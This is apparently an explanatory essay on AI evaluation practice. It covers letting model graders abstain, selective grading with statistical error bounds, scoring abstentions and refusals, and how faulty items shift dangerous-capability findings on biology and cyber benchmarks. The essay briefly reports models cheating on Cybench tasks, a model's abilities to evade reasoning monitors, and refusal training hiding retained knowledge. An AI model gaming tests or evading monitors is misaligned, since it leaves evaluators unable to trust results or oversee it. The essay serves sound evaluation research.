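Test makers can have a single standard without discarding the disagreement. They can apply the published rubric to produce an official score and release the individual verdicts with it. They can also use the disagreement to improve the rubric. In one method that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe, a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If its verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who wrote the policy, since the wording may need to change.

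## Should a model grader be allowed to abstain?

A model grader can also pick out doubtful cases itself, if its instructions let it abstain. Suppose a company has a model grader read 200 transcripts of an AI agent and decide whether the agent did anything unsafe in each one. The grader has good grounds for a verdict on 160 of them, and it finds 16 of those unsafe. The other 40 are doubtful. Of these, 12 are unsafe, so the true total is 28, or 14% of the 200.

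If the grader has to give a verdict on all 200, the measured unsafe rate depends on how it handles the 40 unclear transcripts. If it picks at random, it will call about 20 of them unsafe, and the rate will be about 18%. If it calls a transcript unsafe only when the evidence is clear, the rate will be 8%. Testing more transcripts would not correct either figure, because the grader would handle unclear transcripts the same way in every new batch. The results would also not show that a fifth of the verdicts were guesses. With an abstain option, the company would know which 40 transcripts to give to a person.

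### Doubt behind a firm verdict

Real graders are both noisy and biased. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 model graders on responses to 5,000 prompts. Their ratings of the same response changed between runs and bunched near the top of the scale.

A forced verdict can also hide the cases that people find debatable. *BARC-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents take unsafe actions while carrying out harmless-looking requests. A model grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, decides whether the agent took at least one unsafe action. Three people reviewed 300 of its verdicts, and the majority agreed with 90% of them. The published percentages imply that the reviewers split on about 30 runs. The grader disagreed with the majority on about 25 of those, but on only five of the 270 runs where the reviewers were unanimous. If the grader could have recognised the debatable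 runs and passed them to a person, it would have avoided most of its mistakes. However, the reviewers had seen the grader's verdicts, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

### What developers allow

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, recommends giving a model grader "a way out", such as an instruction to return "Unknown" when it does not have enough information, so that it does not make things up. The guide also recommends a separate grader for each aspect of a task. The tester can then still get a verdict on whether a customer got a refund when the grader for the support agent's tone returns "Unknown". The guide does not explain how to score an "Unknown".

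Many graders have no such option. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared seven models built to grade the safety of chatbot responses, and only Alibaba's Qwen3Guard could return a verdict other than "safe" or "unsafe". According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), its third verdict, "controversial", is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose policy applies. To find examples, the developers trained a stricter and a looser version of the grader and applied the label wherever the two disagreed. Since "controversial" marks a dispute about where to draw the line, a tester would respond by clarifying the rubric. Anthropic's "Unknown" marks missing information, so the tester would instead give the grader more to read.

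Other graders return a set of plausible verdicts instead of one. *CS-WCP* (2026) describes such a method and recommends treating a large set as an abstention.

### How selective grading works

Allowing a grader to return "Unknown" leaves the required level of confidence up to the grader. In selective grading, the people running the evaluation set that level instead. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) develops a version for graders that choose the better of two responses.

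The grader first needs a confidence score for each case. When GPT-4-turbo stated its confidence as a number, that number predicted whether people would agree with its verdict barely better than chance. The probability the model assigned to its own verdict was more informative, but on one dataset it differed from the model's real accuracy by 22 points on average, mostly because it was too high. Jung and colleagues cut this average gap to under 10 points by simulating several annotators. They showed the model five sets of example judgements, each from a different person, and averaged the results, so that confidence fell when the simulated annotators disagreed.

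Next, the testers choose a confidence threshold. They run the grader on cases people have already labelled, 500 in the main experiments. They start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and lower it in steps. At each step they count how many verdicts the grader would issue and how many of those contradict the human label. They stop at the last threshold where they can still be confident that the error rate is below their target. They then accept any verdict whose confidence reaches that threshold and pass the other cases to a stronger grader or a person.

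The observed error rate is not enough to justify that confidence. Suppose that, at some threshold, the grader issues 60 verdicts and all 60 match the human labels. A grader that is wrong 2% of the time would also get 60 right in a row about 30% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson limit is the highest error rate at which a result this good would still happen 5% of the time. If the error rate is e, the chance of 60 correct verdicts is (1 − e)^60. Setting this to 0.05 gives

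e = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

The testers can then say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 4.9%. One mistake among the 60 would raise the limit to about 7.7%, and they would need 93 accepted verdicts with only one mistake to bring it back below 5%.

Jung and colleagues compared methods with and without this margin on 1,000 random splits of the data. They wanted graders of text summaries to agree with people at least 90% of the time. Accepting GPT-4-turbo's verdicts when its confidence was at least 90% met this target in only 42% of the splits. Choosing the lowest confidence threshold with an observed error rate below 10% met it in 47.5%. The method with the margin met it in 90.8%, in line with the 90% it was designed for, but issued verdicts on only 56% of the cases.

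When GPT-4 judged every case in a set of real chatbot conversations, it agreed with people 78% of the time. The selective method reached 80% agreement but judged only 79% of the cases. It tried a small, cheap model first and moved to a stronger one only when the first was not confident enough, so GPT-4 gave only about an eighth of the verdicts.

### Looking things up before abstaining

If a grader is unsure only because it doesn't know a fact, it could look the fact up. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) apply selective grading to general-knowledge answers, with a grader that does not see the official answer. The grader first judges from memory. If its uncertainty is above a threshold, it gets the top three results of a web search and judges again. If its uncertainty is then above a second threshold, it abstains.

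In one case, a model answered that Steve Carell voices a surfer in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Judging from memory, the grader accepted this as "a well-documented fact." After reading the search results, it correctly rejected the answer, because Johnny Depp voiced the character.

Badshah and colleagues studied 32 combinations of four datasets, two answering models and four graders, using 2,000 questions from each dataset. They calibrated the thresholds on half of each dataset, tested them on the other half, and repeated this for 100 random splits. The average error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the chosen limit in every combination. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B grading its own answers. The "strict" columns use a more cautious calibration.

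| Dataset | Error rate if it decides every case | Coverage at a 20% error limit | Same limit, strict | Coverage at a 10% error limit | Same limit, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 16% | 100% | 93% | 63% | 1% |
| PopQA | 12% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 0% |
| Natural Questions | 22% | 82% | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 24% | 74% | 30% | 4% | 0% |

Searching the web made a large difference. From memory alone, the grader could decide only 7% of Natural Questions and 5% of HotpotQA at the 20% error limit. But a 20% limit is generous. The grader met it on TriviaQA and PopQA without abstaining, and few people would rely on a safety test that got one verdict in five wrong. At a 5% limit, the grader could decide 12% of TriviaQA and none of the other three datasets.

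Some of that abstention is unavoidable. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives a minimum. If the average error rate is μ and the limit is α, a grader whose verdicts are simply right or wrong must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of cases, even if it can identify every wrong verdict. For HotpotQA at a 10% limit, that is (0.24 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 16%. The grader abstained on 96%, so its main weakness was in identifying which of its verdicts were wrong. When Badshah and colleagues trained an add-on to predict whether the verdict was correct, coverage rose from 4% to 44%.

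The strict columns correct for a weakness in the guarantee. The Clopper–Pearson limit is valid for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the researchers searched many pairs for the one with the highest coverage, and some pairs will look good by luck. Correcting for the search restores the guarantee but removes nearly all the coverage at the 10% limit. Badshah and colleagues argue that this correction is far too cautious, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases, and that the coverage they could guarantee lies between the two figures. That is plausible, and their measured error rates support it, but the higher figures lack the formal guarantee. Another model decided which answers were correct by comparing them with the official ones, so its mistakes affect every error rate in the table.

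### When the cases change

The guarantee holds only if the new cases come from the same population as the calibration cases. Badshah and colleagues say testers must recalibrate after any change to the task, the tested model or the grader. This is awkward because the usual reason for running a test is to evaluate a new model.

Moderate changes do not always make graders miss their targets. Jung and colleagues calibrated their graders on responses from one group of chatbots and tested them on responses from another. The graders still met the target more than 90% of the time, with slightly lower coverage. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after about three months, many of the pages had changed, but the error rates stayed below the limits.

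Other changes, such as a new task, do more damage. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) fitted adjustments to graders' confidence scores on one task and applied them to another. These adjustments had a harm rate of 34%, compared with 9% for adjustments fitted on 16 labelled cases from the new task. A small sample of fresh labels can therefore be more useful than a large old one. A fall in accuracy was also a poor warning sign, since a formal test based on it had only a 13% chance of detecting a failure, even with 1,024 labelled cases.

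A change in the mix of cases can also cause problems, because an overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a moderate change in the mix pushed at least one group over the error limit in 47% of trials that used a single threshold. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) recommends monitoring for these changes and recalibrating when they pass a preset level.

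In safety tests, the cases that matter most are usually rare. If 3% of transcripts are unsafe, a grader that calls everything safe meets a 5% error limit while missing every unsafe one. Testers therefore need a separate error limit for unsafe transcripts. To show with 95% confidence that a grader misses at most 5% of the unsafe transcripts it decides, they need it to decide at least 59 of them without a mistake. At a rate of 3%, they would have to label about 2,000 random transcripts to find that many.

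### Do graders abstain when they should?

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of graders with and without a suitable abstain option. A panel of three models read factual claims and evidence that annotators had collected, then decided by majority vote whether the evidence supported or refuted each claim. For 150 of the claims, some of the evidence was supporting and some was refuting. When the panel could answer only "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence", it gave a one-sided verdict on 88.7% of these mixed claims. When Xu added "conflicting" as a fourth option, the rate fell to 18.7%.

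The first version already had an option much like Anthropic's "Unknown", but it did not help, because these claims had plenty of evidence. Graders evidently need an option that matches their reason for doubt.

The new option also lowered the panel's accuracy from 95% to 78% on 100 claims with clear evidence, almost entirely because the panel declined claims it could have decided. Whether the option is worth adding depends on how common mixed evidence is. Xu deliberately included many mixed claims, but they make up only 38 of the 500 claims in the part of the dataset that supplied most of the others. With that mix, the fourth option would prevent about 27 one-sided verdicts and lose about 73 correct ones. That is worthwhile if a person then reviews the declined claims, but probably not otherwise.

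The wording of the instructions matters almost as much as offering the option to abstain. Xu's prompt described in detail when to answer "conflicting", told the models not to reduce mixed evidence to one side, and gave three examples. Four newer models still gave one-sided verdicts on 21% to 48% of the mixed claims. With a neutral prompt that only named the four options, they did so on 59% to 64%. Adding "Unknown" to a list of verdicts without further instructions is therefore unlikely to help much.

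A confidence threshold that removed most of these mistakes would also have removed many correct verdicts. The panel's average confidence was 90% when it wrongly took a side and 93% when it rightly did. In one mistake, it answered "refuted" with 96% confidence to the claim "face masks cause hypoxia" (a shortage of oxygen). The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time.

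In a separate conversation, Xu asked each model whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. The two models that passed Xu's checks on this question identified the conflict in about two-thirds of the mixed claims on which they had taken a side. This suggests asking a grader for its verdict and, separately, whether the evidence conflicts. However, Xu's results depend on the dataset's own labels, and no independent reviewers have confirmed which claims are mixed.

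Some models instead abstain too much. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), models had to pick the correct statement of a court's holding, the legal point that a case decided. In one version, 1,670 of the 5,314 questions had no correct option, so models should have abstained on them. A model called Jev wrongly picked an option on about 129 fewer of these questions than Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Jev also abstained on about 955 questions that did have a correct answer, while Gemini did so on fewer than 292. Jev therefore made at least five extra needless abstentions for every wrong answer it avoided. These models were answering questions, not grading, but a grader faces the same trade-off.

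An abstention may not come from the grader. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined 33 cases in which a fact-checking system had returned "not enough information" when it should have reached a verdict. The grader had abstained in 15 of them, and a validation rule had overridden its verdict in the other 18. On one dataset, the rules cut accuracy from 71% to 65%. The final results made the grader look overcautious, and the researchers found the cause only by recording the verdicts before and after the rules applied. Using a larger grader would not have fixed the rules, and larger models did not abstain less.

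### What to do with the undecided cases

Suppose the grader abstains on the 40 doubtful transcripts out of the 200 in the example. Twelve of them are unsafe, but the company does not know this. If it reports only the decided cases, the unsafe rate is 16 out of 160, or 10%. Even if every verdict the grader gave is right, anywhere from none to all of the 40 could be unsafe, so the true rate across the 200 could be anywhere from 8% to 28%.

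| Treatment of the 40 abstentions | Calculation | Reported unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 16 ÷ 160 | 10% |
| Count them as safe | 16 ÷ 200 | 8% |
| Count them as failures (unsafe) | 56 ÷ 200 | 28% |
| Have people decide all of them | 28 ÷ 200 | 14% |
| Report worst-case bounds | 16 ÷ 200 to 56 ÷ 200 | 8% to 28% |

Dropping these cases is easy and common. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues left a response out of the accuracy figure when the grader that checked answers returned anything but "correct" or "incorrect". *Who Judges the Judges?* likewise leaves out verdicts that a program could not read, including 625 from one of its seven graders. This does little harm if the dropped cases are few and similar to the rest.

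The items a grader abstains on usually differ from those it decides. In Jung and colleagues' study, an average of 90% of people shared the majority view on the cases the graders decided, compared with 82% on those they declined. In safety grading, the figures in *Who Judges the Judges?* imply that Qwen3Guard left about 3,300 of some 35,000 responses undecided. About 31% of those were unsafe according to the benchmark's labels, compared with 19% of the responses it decided. Dropping the undecided responses would therefore make the tested models look safer than they are. The labels came mostly from other AI models, with experts checking samples.

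Graders may also abstain most often where a mistake would do the most harm. A long technical transcript is harder to assess than a short chat, and a model's safety training may lead it to refuse to assess dangerous material. A tester who drops these cases is left with routine ones, without the cases that prompted the test.

Dropping abstentions also rewards confusing output, as dropping split verdicts does. If the agent described its actions too unclearly for the grader to reach a verdict in ten of the 16 unsafe transcripts, the reported rate would fall from 10% to 4% (six of 150). If developers train a model to lower its reported rate, the training will favour confusing transcripts as well as safe ones, even if nobody intends it to.

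Counting abstentions as failures removes that advantage, since the rate stays at 28% however many unsafe transcripts become unclear. But it also penalizes the tested model for its grader's limitations. A developer could then improve the result by choosing a grader that guesses "safe" instead of abstaining, which would bring back the original problem. This harsh rule suits a first screening, where a bad result leads to a closer look before any decision.

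Escalating the cases to people is the only treatment that adds information, and they don't have to read all 40 transcripts. If they read 20 chosen at random and find six unsafe, the best estimate of the unsafe rate for the whole set is 14%, and the worst-case bounds narrow from 8–28% to 11–21%.

Even high coverage leaves people a lot of work on a large test. Jung and colleagues begin with the problem of judging a million pairs of responses, and at 79% coverage people would still have to judge about 210,000 of them. Human reviewers also disagree more about the cases a grader passes on, so a single reviewer's verdict may not settle them. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that once a grader passes cases on, the output of the whole system is what matters. If a grader decides 80% of cases and is right on 95% of those, and reviewers are right on 82% of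 the rest, the system is right on about 92%.

Testers can reduce human review by sending people only the cases that automated checks leave unresolved. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, uses a program to check what the agent did and a model to interpret it. Together they matched the final labels on 96% of runs, and people reviewed the uncertain or contradictory ones. *Who Judges the Judges?* had three models assess each response to produce its reference labels. People checked 20% of the responses on which all three agreed, 40% of those with a two-to-one split and 80% of those on which all three differed. Some unanimous cases need checking because the models can all make the same mistake without abstaining.

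When nobody can review the cases a grader abstains on, upper and lower bounds are the most honest result to report. Qwen3Guard can produce both, because its strict mode counts "controversial" responses as unsafe and its loose mode counts them as safe. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, the strict mode caught 60% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 15% of safe ones, while the loose mode caught 45% and wrongly flagged 7%.

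Reporting both modes lets readers choose the one that suits their purpose. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives both scores for each benchmark, but its headline average uses whichever mode did better on each one. That choice requires seeing the results first, so someone using the grader on new material could not make it.

When a grader abstains, it helps to ask for its reason and for the verdict it would give if it had to choose, as with a tested model. The tester can then check how often these provisional verdicts are right on the transcripts that people review, and decide whether to use them on the rest.

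## How do these choices affect findings of dangerous capability?

Faulty items often lower every model's score by a similar amount, so correcting them tends to leave a benchmark's ranking much the same. A dangerous-capability evaluation compares a score with a fixed threshold, so the same error can change the finding. When OpenAI published its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, it warned that flawed evaluations can give a false understanding of capabilities, "misrepresenting safety cases" (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

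### Biology tests

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, is a set of 4,157 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). Because the test is public, most questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, not the most dangerous knowledge.

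Evaluators have used different numbers of these questions. The original biology section has 1,520, but *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), an assessment of a coding model, used 1,273. GPT-4 got 81.6% of the original section right. If the smaller set is part of the larger one, GPT-4's score on it could be anywhere from 78%, if it got all 247 missing questions right, to 97%, if it got them all wrong. Llama 4 Maverick's 86.4% on the smaller set therefore doesn't show that the model has more biology knowledge than GPT-4.

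The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) contains questions about problems in laboratory work, some with an image. It comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), PhD-level virologists wrote and peer-reviewed the 322 questions. (A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a new model.) Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one.

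That rule makes lucky guesses rare but also makes the test sensitive to mistakes in the answer key. If 2% of the statements had the wrong key, independently of one another, a fully correct answer would fail on about 8% of the four-statement questions and 18% of the ten-statement questions.

Thirty-six virology experts averaged 22.1% on the VCT. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats any score at or above that average as notable. OpenAI uses a threshold of 31%, roughly the 80th-percentile expert score. OpenAI uses the VCT as one of four tests of whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's results with refusals counted first as failures and then as passes.

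| Test | Questions | Refusals as failures | Refusals as passes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (errors in published lab protocols) | 108 | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 156 | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI concluded that Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds. If it had counted refusals as failures, the number would have been two.

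Even a small change in how a developer runs a test can move a score by a few points. When Anthropic updated its version of the VCT to work with newer models' reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not consider the differences meaningful, and both models were far above the threshold. On a longer virology task, however, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 against a threshold of 0.80, so a drop of the same size could have put it below the threshold.

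### Cyber and autonomy tests

Cybench is a set of tasks from professional-level hacking competitions. The candidate must break into a system or crack a code to find a hidden string called a flag. *Cybench* (2024) uses the time that the first human team took to solve each task as a guide to its difficulty. Disputes about the right answer are unlikely when the answer is a flag. Broken environments are a bigger problem, since these tasks depend on a lot of software starting and running correctly.

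Testers usually void the tasks they cannot run. *CyberEvolver* (2026), for example, reports leaving out eight of 200 hacking tasks because they would not start reliably. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it ran only 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks because of infrastructure constraints, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber part of its system card. The model solved all 35 and would have scored 87.5% even if it had failed the other five, so the omission hardly matters. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used the UK AI Security Institute's version of Cybench and gives the full set as 39 tasks. Two scores labelled "Cybench" may therefore have different denominators.

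Undeserved passes are harder to deal with. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) examined 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. On five of them, every pass under the ordinary prompt came from cheating. On one, a cryptography task called "partial-tenacity", the published percentages imply that 18 of 22 models tried to cheat. Ten models passed, all without solving the task.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, an unintended solution can be as worrying as the intended one. ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in a browser. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw described to it, then recalled a different flaw and used that to take control of the program. Astra scored 100% on the whole benchmark, which OpenAI thinks may be inflated because its training data included old vulnerabilities. ExploitGym, a similar benchmark, gives credit only if an AI judge confirms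 that the model used the intended flaw.

The stricter rule is right if the question is whether the model can work out an attack on a particular weakness. It is less suitable if the question is whether the model can break into the system at all, because a model that gets in through a different weakness has still broken in. OpenAI dealt with the memorisation separately by building a second version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra also did well on that version and found two previously unknown flaws in the process.

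Grading problems also affect cyber tests. In SEC-bench Pro, models must find known flaws in browser software, and a public grader checks whether they have triggered the right one. OpenAI found that the grader could not trace causes accurately enough, which limited the score any model could reach. OpenAI added an AI agent to check the cause and reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer.

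The same card reports two more remedies used in tests of whether a model could speed up AI research. OpenAI dropped a test called OPQA partly because some of its problems could not be solved under test conditions, which made the overall results hard to interpret. In another test, the model has to train a smaller model, and an AI judge gives a score of zero to any attempt it classifies as cheating.

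### Which way each fault pushes

Overly strict tests and wrong answer keys usually make a model look less capable than it is, while low-coverage tests, leaked hints and memorised keys usually make it look more capable. In a safety evaluation, underestimating a model's capability can lead a developer to release a dangerous model without safeguards, and overestimating it can lead the developer to restrict a harmless one.

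Memorisation is a special case because, in a test of knowledge, the memorised answer may itself be hazardous. If a model knows the answer to a WMDP question only because it has read WMDP, it can still tell a user. A memorised solution to a hacking task is less useful to an attacker, whose target will probably be different.

A single test can also both understate and overstate a model's capability. Anthropic has used a SecureBio evaluation that tests whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past DNA sellers' screening. Anthropic warns that the automatic scoring may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not produce a working virus. It plans to stop using the evaluation because it has come to doubt that the scores indicate whether the designs are biologically viable.

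The threshold for that test makes strict scoring especially harmful. To reach even the "low concern" level, a model must meet all five criteria for all ten pathogens using at least one method, which is 50 checks. If each check independently had a 2% chance of rejecting sound work, a model that did everything right would pass all 50 only about 36% of the time on a single attempt, so a developer that requires a perfect score to raise the alarm needs a nearly perfect grader. Errors at that rate would not explain Mythos 5.1's result, because a model with a perfect design for each pathogen would still have passed about nine, and Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for just one.

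Voiding faulty items may remove the only evidence about a critical step. WMDP's chemistry section has 412 questions, of which 20 are about purification. If reviewers found all 20 faulty and voided them, the score would move by at most about five points, and a reader would not know that the test no longer covered purification. Failure at any one required step can stop the whole process, so leaving one step untested can matter more than a five-point change in the total. Reports should therefore list voided items by the step they test.

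The gap is larger in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection AI ran the VCT on its open-weight model without the 172 of 279 questions that need images, and rated the model's biological risk "Limited". Leaving out questions the model can't read is reasonable, because failures on them would reveal little about its knowledge of virology. But the remaining 107 questions support a narrower conclusion than the full test, and someone who downloads the model could describe an image in words or have another model do it.

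### Showing that a model lacks a capability, or that it has one

A developer may want to show that its model lacks a dangerous capability, so that it can release the model with ordinary safeguards. An outside researcher may want to show that a model has the capability, so that the developer will act. These claims need different treatment of disputed items, because each claim should hold even if every dispute is resolved against the person making the claim.

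A hypothetical test has 100 tasks and a threshold of 60%. Reviewers dispute 20 of the tasks, and the other 80 are sound. Model C passes 45 sound tasks and 3 disputed ones. Model D passes 52 sound tasks and 12 disputed ones.

| Rule for the 20 disputed tasks | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original scoring | 48% | 64% |
| Void | 56% | 65% |
| Count as passed | 65% | 72% |
| Count as failed | 45% | 52% |

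C's developer wants to claim that C is below the threshold. C's original score and its score with the disputed tasks voided are both below it. But if strict tests rejected correct work on the disputed tasks, C's true score could be as high as 65%, so the developer has not shown that C lacks the capability. The developer could make the claim if C had passed at most 39 of the sound tasks, because 20 more passes would then bring its score to only 59%.

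A researcher wants to claim that D is above the threshold. Again the first two scores agree, but D's 12 disputed passes may be due to low-coverage tests. Without those passes, D scores 52%. The claim would be safe only if D had passed at least 60 of the sound tasks.

Knowing the direction of a fault can support either claim. If all 20 disputed tasks have low-coverage tests and no other fault, C's failures on them are real, so its score cannot rise above 48% and its developer can say that C falls short. If all 20 have strict tests and no other fault, D's 12 passes are real and it keeps its 64%. Reviewers who cannot repair a task should therefore at least record whether it is more likely to accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones.

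Astra passed about 180 of the 322 VCT questions, and the expert threshold is about 100. About 80 of those passes, a quarter of the test, would have to be undeserved for Astra to fall below it, so the result is strong evidence that Astra outperforms most virologists on this test. On ProtocolQA, Astra passed 49 of 108 questions, even with refusals counted as passes, and the threshold is 59. If the grading wrongly rejected ten of its answers, about 9% of the test, its correct score would reach the threshold. That margin is narrow, given that reviewers have found flaw rates of about 6% to 30% in other well-known benchmarks.

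Neither calculation settles whether the model is dangerous, because the test may not measure the right thing. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to turn that knowledge into a working plan. WMDP is therefore better suited to showing that a capability is absent than that it is present. Many practical tests are better suited to showing that a capability is present. A model that breaks into a well-defended system has shown that it can, while one that fails might have succeeded with more time or better tools. For this reason, OpenAI calls its evaluation results a lower bound on what a model could do.

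OpenAI's cyber assessment of Astra went through both stages. Before the release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest level of cyber risk, "Critical". By the time of the system card, it had concluded that Astra met that threshold. The evidence included an attack on a widely used web browser. Astra found a way in after 29 hours, but experts discovered that the test version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public one. This fault in the item could have produced a false alarm. OpenAI repaired it by asking Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

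If disputed items count as passed, a bad enough test can't be used to clear any model. With 60 disputed tasks out of 100, even a model that failed every task would reach a threshold of 60%. This can be raised as an objection to the rule, but a test in that state shouldn't be used to clear a model. The developer can repair the items, buy a better test or bring other evidence.

A better objection is that caution has drawbacks. Anthropic restricts access to some of Mythos 5.1's abilities in biology research that has both peaceful and harmful uses, even though it concluded that the model is below its threshold for novel weapons. Such restrictions can hinder vaccine development. Whether to accept them depends on how severe the harm would be, which a scoring rule can't determine. OpenAI, for example, admits in *ChatGPT agent* that it has no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully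 help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it chose to apply the safeguards anyway. Stating the decision this way is much clearer than adjusting the score until it crosses the threshold.

### Refusals and crashed runs

A model that refuses a question about pathogens may still know the answer, so the result is missing, just as it would be if the computer had crashed. Missing results can matter a lot. Astra's two scores on the 60-question test of tacit knowledge imply that it got 38 questions right and refused or only partly answered 16 others.

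| Treatment of the 16 refusals | Calculation | Score | Against the 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 38 ÷ 60 | 63% | Below |
| Drop | 38 ÷ 44 | 86% | Above |
| Count as passes | 54 ÷ 60 | 90% | Above |

Counting the 16 refusals as failures assumes that Astra would have got all of them wrong. It would have stayed below the threshold only if it had got at least seven wrong, yet it missed only six of the 44 questions it answered. The rule also means that a developer could lower a model's measured capability by training it to refuse more often, even though the model would keep the knowledge. Attackers could still reach that knowledge because, as Li and colleagues point out, adversarial prompts can get round refusal training.

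SecureBio dropped the refusals when it tested an earlier version of Astra on the VCT and reported 57.8%. OpenAI counts them as passes. The two rules lead to the same conclusion on the VCT. But the refused questions are unlikely to resemble the others, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests is presumably most likely to refuse the most dangerous ones.

Counting refusals as passes is the right choice for supporting a claim that a model lacks a capability, but it measures progress poorly. Some of Astra's adjusted scores are much higher than earlier models' scores, and OpenAI attributes most of the increase to more frequent refusals. If refusals are few, publishing their number is enough. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* notes that one model refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, so no way of scoring those refusals could move its scores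 by more than two points.

The best remedy is to get the missing answers, which developers can do by running the test on a "helpful-only" version of the model, one that has not had the training that makes it refuse. Anthropic did this for the tests on which refusals were a problem, using an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5.1. The helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, and an earlier snapshot may differ from the released model in other ways. For two of its newer tests of biological design, OpenAI reports scores for both versions of Astra. The helpful-only version did better at predicting which animals' cells a coronavirus can enter (0.45 against 0.42) but worse at predicting the effects of changes to a protein (0.35 against 0.40). OpenAI took the higher score in each case, which is the cautious choice.

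Crashed runs need a similar distinction. If the testers' server fails, the result is missing. If the model deletes a file it needs and cannot continue, it has failed, at least on that attempt. Suppose a tester starts 50 runs, of which 10 crash for reasons unrelated to the model and 12 of the other 40 succeed. The success rate is 24% if the tester counts crashes as failures and 30% if the tester drops them, but it could have been as high as 44% if all 10 crashed runs would have succeeded. Rerunning those 10 would usually take less work than deciding how to count them.

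Crashes lower scores more when a task counts as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt has a 76% chance of solving a task in four independent attempts, but only a 51% chance if two of the four crash.

A run in which the model cheated also gives incomplete evidence. It should not count towards a claim that the model can solve the task, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't have solved it honestly, because the model never had to. On the five Cybench tasks where all the passes came from cheating, scoring those passes as zero is right if an evaluator wants to prove ability, but proving inability requires closing the loophole and running the model again.

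Sometimes a whole test is missing. The UK AI Security Institute examined whether Astra could evade systems that monitor its reasoning, but could not complete the tests in which the model works as an agent. According to the summary in OpenAI's card, the institute found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra succeeds and made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall. It also warned that its estimate of how well Astra does mathematics without written reasoning may be too high because of contamination.

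### Rescoring the human baseline

Many thresholds come from human scores, so a change to the items should change the threshold too. If ProtocolQA's graders wrongly rejected ten of Astra's answers, they probably also rejected some correct answers from the 19 scientists whose 80th-percentile score set the 54% threshold. Regrading only Astra would raise its score to 54.6%, just above the threshold. If regrading the scientists raised the threshold to 60%, Astra would still be below it.

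Voiding questions could even make the threshold for the tacit-knowledge test impossible to exceed. OpenAI calls its 80% threshold a "consensus expert baseline", based on the experts' most common response to each question. This appears to mean that the most common response matched the key on 48 of the 60 questions. On the other 12, either the experts' most common response or the key was wrong. The questions are meant to be obscure, so the experts may well have been wrong. But if reviewers distrusted those 12 keys and voided the questions, the experts' score would become 48 out of 48, raising the threshold to 100%. If reviewers kept the threshold at 80%, they would be comparing the model with people who had taken a harder test.

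The available data also limit which remedies testers can use. To void or relabel a question, they need each expert's answer to it, not just the group average. To repair a question, they need the experts to come back, which is much harder to arrange than rerunning a model. OpenAI set its VCT threshold using the experts' percentiles from SecureBio's paper, but percentiles alone are not enough to recalculate the threshold if a question turns out to be faulty.

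Cybench avoids part of this difficulty because each task has its own human standard, the time the first team took to solve it. Leaving out five tasks doesn't change the standards for the other 35, but it may change the conclusion if the five include the tasks that took people longest.

### Choosing the rule after seeing the score

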